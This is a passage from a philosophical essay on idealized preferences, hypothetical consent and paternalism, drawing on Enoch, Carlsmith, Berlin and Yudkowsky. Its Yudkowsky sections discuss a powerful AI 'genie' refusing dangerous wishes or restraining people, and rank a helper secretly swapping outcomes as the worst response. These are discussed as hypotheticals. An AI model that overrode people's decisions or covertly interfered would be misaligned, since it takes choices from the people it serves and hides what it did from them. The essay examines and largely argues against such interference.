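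His reason also doesn't justify every part of "calm, informed and deliberating". It justifies imagining the person calm when agitation would distort their forecast, as hunger did for the people bidding on snacks. It doesn't justify removing Fred's hatred of Steve, since Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like. It also doesn't explain why Francene should rank her three cities if she already knows what a holiday in each would be like. Those changes need another justification, such as Fred's own wish to stop hating.

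Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealising can serve different purposes in a subjectivist theory. He rejects Enoch's conclusion, arguing that subjectivism itself requires theorists to idealise people's attitudes. But he concedes that it doesn't require this in the way most subjectivists think, so the usual appeal to full information or full experience needs a different defence.

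A defender could also compare value with colour. Perhaps a tomato is red because of how it looks to people, yet nobody thinks we must count how it looks under a blue lamp. If we can favour daylight without believing that redness is independent of human eyes, perhaps we can favour calm without believing that goodness is independent of human wants. The defender can use this comparison to answer the charge that any such choice of conditions is arbitrary. It is less useful for deciding which conditions to choose, because people readily agree to judge a tomato's colour in daylight but disagree about whether to judge a career when calm or when excited.

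### Choosing as a way of making values

Carlsmith has a different worry, about relying on an idealised self for guidance. Suppose Ines thinks she should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and then she gets full information. She still has to decide about Toronto, but her theory now implies only that she should do whatever she ends up choosing. Any choice would be right by that standard, so the theory can't help her make one.

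A theory could avoid this circle by relying on what Ines would desire instead of what she would do, because desires often arise without anyone choosing them. But her desires conflict, and she would still have to resolve that conflict.

Carlsmith thinks people must partly create their values by choosing. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's term "passive" for people who treat their values as already fixed, so that they can only discover and obey them. When a friend was upset at the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self. If he would become a Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal, that would be one more fact about him, and he would still have to decide how to respond to it.

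Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how a choice can follow no standard without being arbitrary. His point also matters little in the diamond case, because Fred can discover that he has picked the wrong box without creating a value. It matters for Ines, who may have no settled preference until she commits herself. Even a perfect prediction of her decision can't replace it, just as a man's sister can't make him engaged today by announcing that he will propose next month, even if he is certain to do so.

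### Consent that nobody gave

Rulers have often claimed to know what their subjects really want. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) distinguished negative freedom (the absence of interference by other people) from positive freedom (being one's own master). He warned that people have used the idea of positive freedom to control and repress others.

Berlin traced the danger to a seemingly harmless metaphor in which one part of a person rules and another obeys. Someone who overcomes a craving may see herself this way, call the ruling part her real self, and identify it with reason or with whatever calculates her long-term satisfaction. A government can then claim to speak for that self. If it treats what she would choose as what she does choose, it can force her to do something and call the result her own will. The calm, informed and deliberating chooser closely fits Berlin's description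 of the real self.

Berlin accepted that people may rightly give up some liberty for the sake of justice or equality, but insisted that they have still lost liberty. Similarly, a doctor who ties a delirious patient to his bed may be right to do it, but she has used force and must justify it as force. If she says that the patient's real self wants to be tied down, she is claiming that there is nothing to justify.

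The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point in criticising Rawls, who had based principles of justice on a contract that people would make under imaginary conditions. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one. Similarly, a runner who would have won if she had slept better doesn't get the medal. According to *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (Fox, 2014), social contract theorists have since mainly used hypothetical agreement to justify principles, and have avoided the question of how it could bind anyone.

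Enoch, who had criticised idealising in 2005, later defended a limited role for hypothetical choices in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He compares two unconscious patients who each need a blood transfusion to survive. The first would agree to it if she were conscious. The second is a Christian Scientist and would refuse on religious grounds. Neither has said whether she wants one, and Enoch stipulates that surviving would be equally good for both. He is sure there is still some moral difference between treating the first and treating the second, but he isn't sure it makes one transfusion permissible and the other wrong.

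One objection is that the first patient's hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for the transfusion. She would agree because she wants to live and cares about her family and projects, and those facts seem to justify the transfusion by themselves. Enoch answers with a comparison. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent can help explain why the doctor may treat her.

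This answer works better for some idealising conditions than for others. Enoch thinks it may well succeed for "if she were conscious" or "if he were well informed". It is more doubtful for "if he were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to accept. If the doctor imagines the Christian Scientist with enough knowledge and argument to lose her faith, she may accept the transfusion, and the difference between the two patients disappears. The doctor would then be respecting the wishes of someone without her deepest commitment.

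Enoch also separates two things people value in autonomy, as he does again in *False Consciousness for Liberals*. Non-alienation is, roughly, living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is being the one who decides. He concludes that hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. An unconscious patient can't exercise sovereignty over the transfusion, so a doctor who follows the patient's commitments protects as much of her autonomy as anyone can at that moment. If she were awake and refusing, treating her would take the decision away from her, however well the treatment fitted her commitments.

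### Yudkowsky's limits

Yudkowsky measures how far a volition is from the person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero". He thinks that someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, so only short-distance volitions qualify. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision stands. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling in other people's lives "for their own good". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He allows exceptions, such as between parents and children.

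This rule doesn't oblige anyone to help Fred kill Steve. Fred's volition not to kill Steve is only a medium-distance one, so Fred might hear the case against his hatred and reject it. But Yudkowsky says he would still refuse to help, because murder conflicts with his own ethics. A bystander could also stop Fred to protect Steve, without any theory of what Fred really wants. The difficult cases are those where the helper would override someone purely for that person's own sake.

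Yudkowsky doesn't think the same rule is safe for a genie, his stand-in for a very powerful AI. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that warns him when a wish is dangerous but grants it if he insists. Fred finds the warnings insolent, orders the genie to obey, and dies. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. Unlike most friends, a genie can make a careless sentence fatal. That is a reason for it to refuse dangerous wishes, but refusing is much milder than imposing an outcome Fred never asked for.

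The difference fits Yudkowsky's view that distant volitions should weigh more as a "no" than as a "yes", as in his cheesecake example. A "no" rules out only a small part of the possible future, whereas a "yes" steers people towards one small part of it. If a remote idealised self recommends something incomprehensible, the actual person can't tell whether that self has become wise or gone wrong. Such advice may also connect with nothing the person cares about, which is Rosati's worry about alien selves. Obeying a mistaken warning will usually harm the person less than carrying out a mistaken plan.

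A distant "no" can restrain either the helper or the person being helped, though. Suppose Fred's distant idealised self would object to selling his house. If the objection applies only to the helper, Fred can still sell the house himself. If it applies to Fred, the helper has to stop him from selling his own house, which is the kind of interference Berlin feared. Yudkowsky's example includes restraints on people, because his AI would prevent them from destroying cheesecakes. The case for listening to a distant "no" is much stronger when it restrains only the helper.

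The rule also depends on what will happen if nobody acts. "Don't operate" and "don't leave her untreated" both sound cautious, but one of them may be fatal. When both choices completely change a person's life, as they might for Storar, wording one as a refusal doesn't make it safer.

### Ways of helping Fred, from best to worst

Yudkowsky lists several ways to respond when Fred asks for box A, but doesn't rank them. The table orders them by how far Fred can still decide for himself and correct a helper who has misjudged him.

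| Response | What Fred can still do |
|---|---|
| 1. Tell him that the diamond is in box B. | Ask how the helper knows, then choose either box. |
| 2. Open both boxes and let him look. | Choose either box without having to trust the helper, but no longer choose to be surprised. |
| 3. Say nothing, so that he learns from his mistake. | Choose either box, but without a fact that the helper could have given him. |
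| 4. Hand him box B unasked. | Object, and ask for box A. |
| 5. Destroy box A with a flamethrower. | Object, but too late to get box A. |
| 6. Secretly move the diamond into box A. | Nothing, because he doesn't know that anyone has interfered. |

The secret swap gives Fred no chance to correct the helper. It may look like the best response because he gets both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, so none of the complaints about giving him the wrong box applies. But perhaps he had promised the contents of box B to his sister, and the helper has taken them from her. Or perhaps he wanted to find out how good his guesses are and, believing this guess was right, will bet his savings on the next one. The helper may be wrong about Fred after any of these responses, but only the secret swap leaves him unaware that there is something to put right.

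The order can change with the stakes. If box A held a bomb, letting Fred learn from his mistake would be the worst response, and destroying the box from a safe distance might be the best. If Fred had good reason to distrust the helper, opening the boxes would be better than telling him.

Either of the first two responses usually makes the counterfactual question unnecessary. If Fred hears where the diamond is and says, "Then I'll take B," the helper no longer needs to imagine what an informed Fred would choose. If he says he still wants box A, the helper misunderstood him, or at least his volition was further away than it seemed, and the helper can ask why. In both cases Fred makes the decision himself, which he can't do if the helper acts on a prediction.

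The same approach would help Nadia and the tenant, since someone could tell them what they need to know. When the problem is anger or haste, a helper can often suggest waiting until morning and then ask again. The helper isn't perfectly neutral, because they choose which facts to mention and how to put them, but the person can object to what the helper says, which an imagined person can't do.

A smoker who refuses to hear about his lungs is a harder case. He could listen and has decided not to, so the helper cannot say that informing him is impossible and use that as a reason to act on what he would choose if he listened. Under Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers, the smoker's decision stands unless he would readily agree afterwards that the helper had been right to ignore it.

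### When informing is impossible

Sometimes there is no time to inform a person before acting. In an example that Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge, and the only person who knows it is unstable doesn't speak his language. She holds him back. He struggles to get past her, so she is acting against his expressed wish. Her justification is that he would stop if he knew about the danger, and it lasts only until an interpreter arrives. If he then understands the danger and still wants to cross, she can no longer claim to be doing what he would want if he were informed.

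Unconscious patients can't hear an explanation, so doctors have to rely on what the patient has said before, or on relatives, who often guess wrongly. Barnbaum (1996), in *Euthanasia and counterfactual consent*, argues that what a patient would have agreed to can justify some acts of euthanasia, and that actual consent is not always preferable. She asks what the patient would say partly because some people will put up with far more pain than others, which a doctor who consulted only her own judgment would overlook. Yet Barnbaum concludes that neither living wills nor surrogates provide sufficient evidence of what a patient would agree to. A mistake about euthanasia also can't be reversed, unlike wrongly taking a pen from a colleague's desk.

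In other cases the person is awake, but explaining the choice won't work. The man who thinks he is James Bond won't believe that he is deluded. But his sister can appeal to his wish to keep his family before anyone considers forcing him to see a psychiatrist. The hunter-gatherer Fred might agree to a detailed AI design after hearing it explained, but that agreement would mean very little. Nobody could have explained the choice about transfusions to Storar.

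Asking someone what she wants can also spoil it. A husband planning a surprise party can't ask his wife whether she would like it without giving it away, so he has to rely on what he knows of her. If she has always said that she hates surprises, he should believe her. Other decisions are too small to be worth a conversation. In a case that Enoch credits to Tom Dougherty, a train reaches its last stop and one passenger is still asleep. Another passenger gently touches her shoulder, assuming she would want to be woken. If she says that she works for the railway and is sleeping there until her shift starts, he can apologise and leave her alone.
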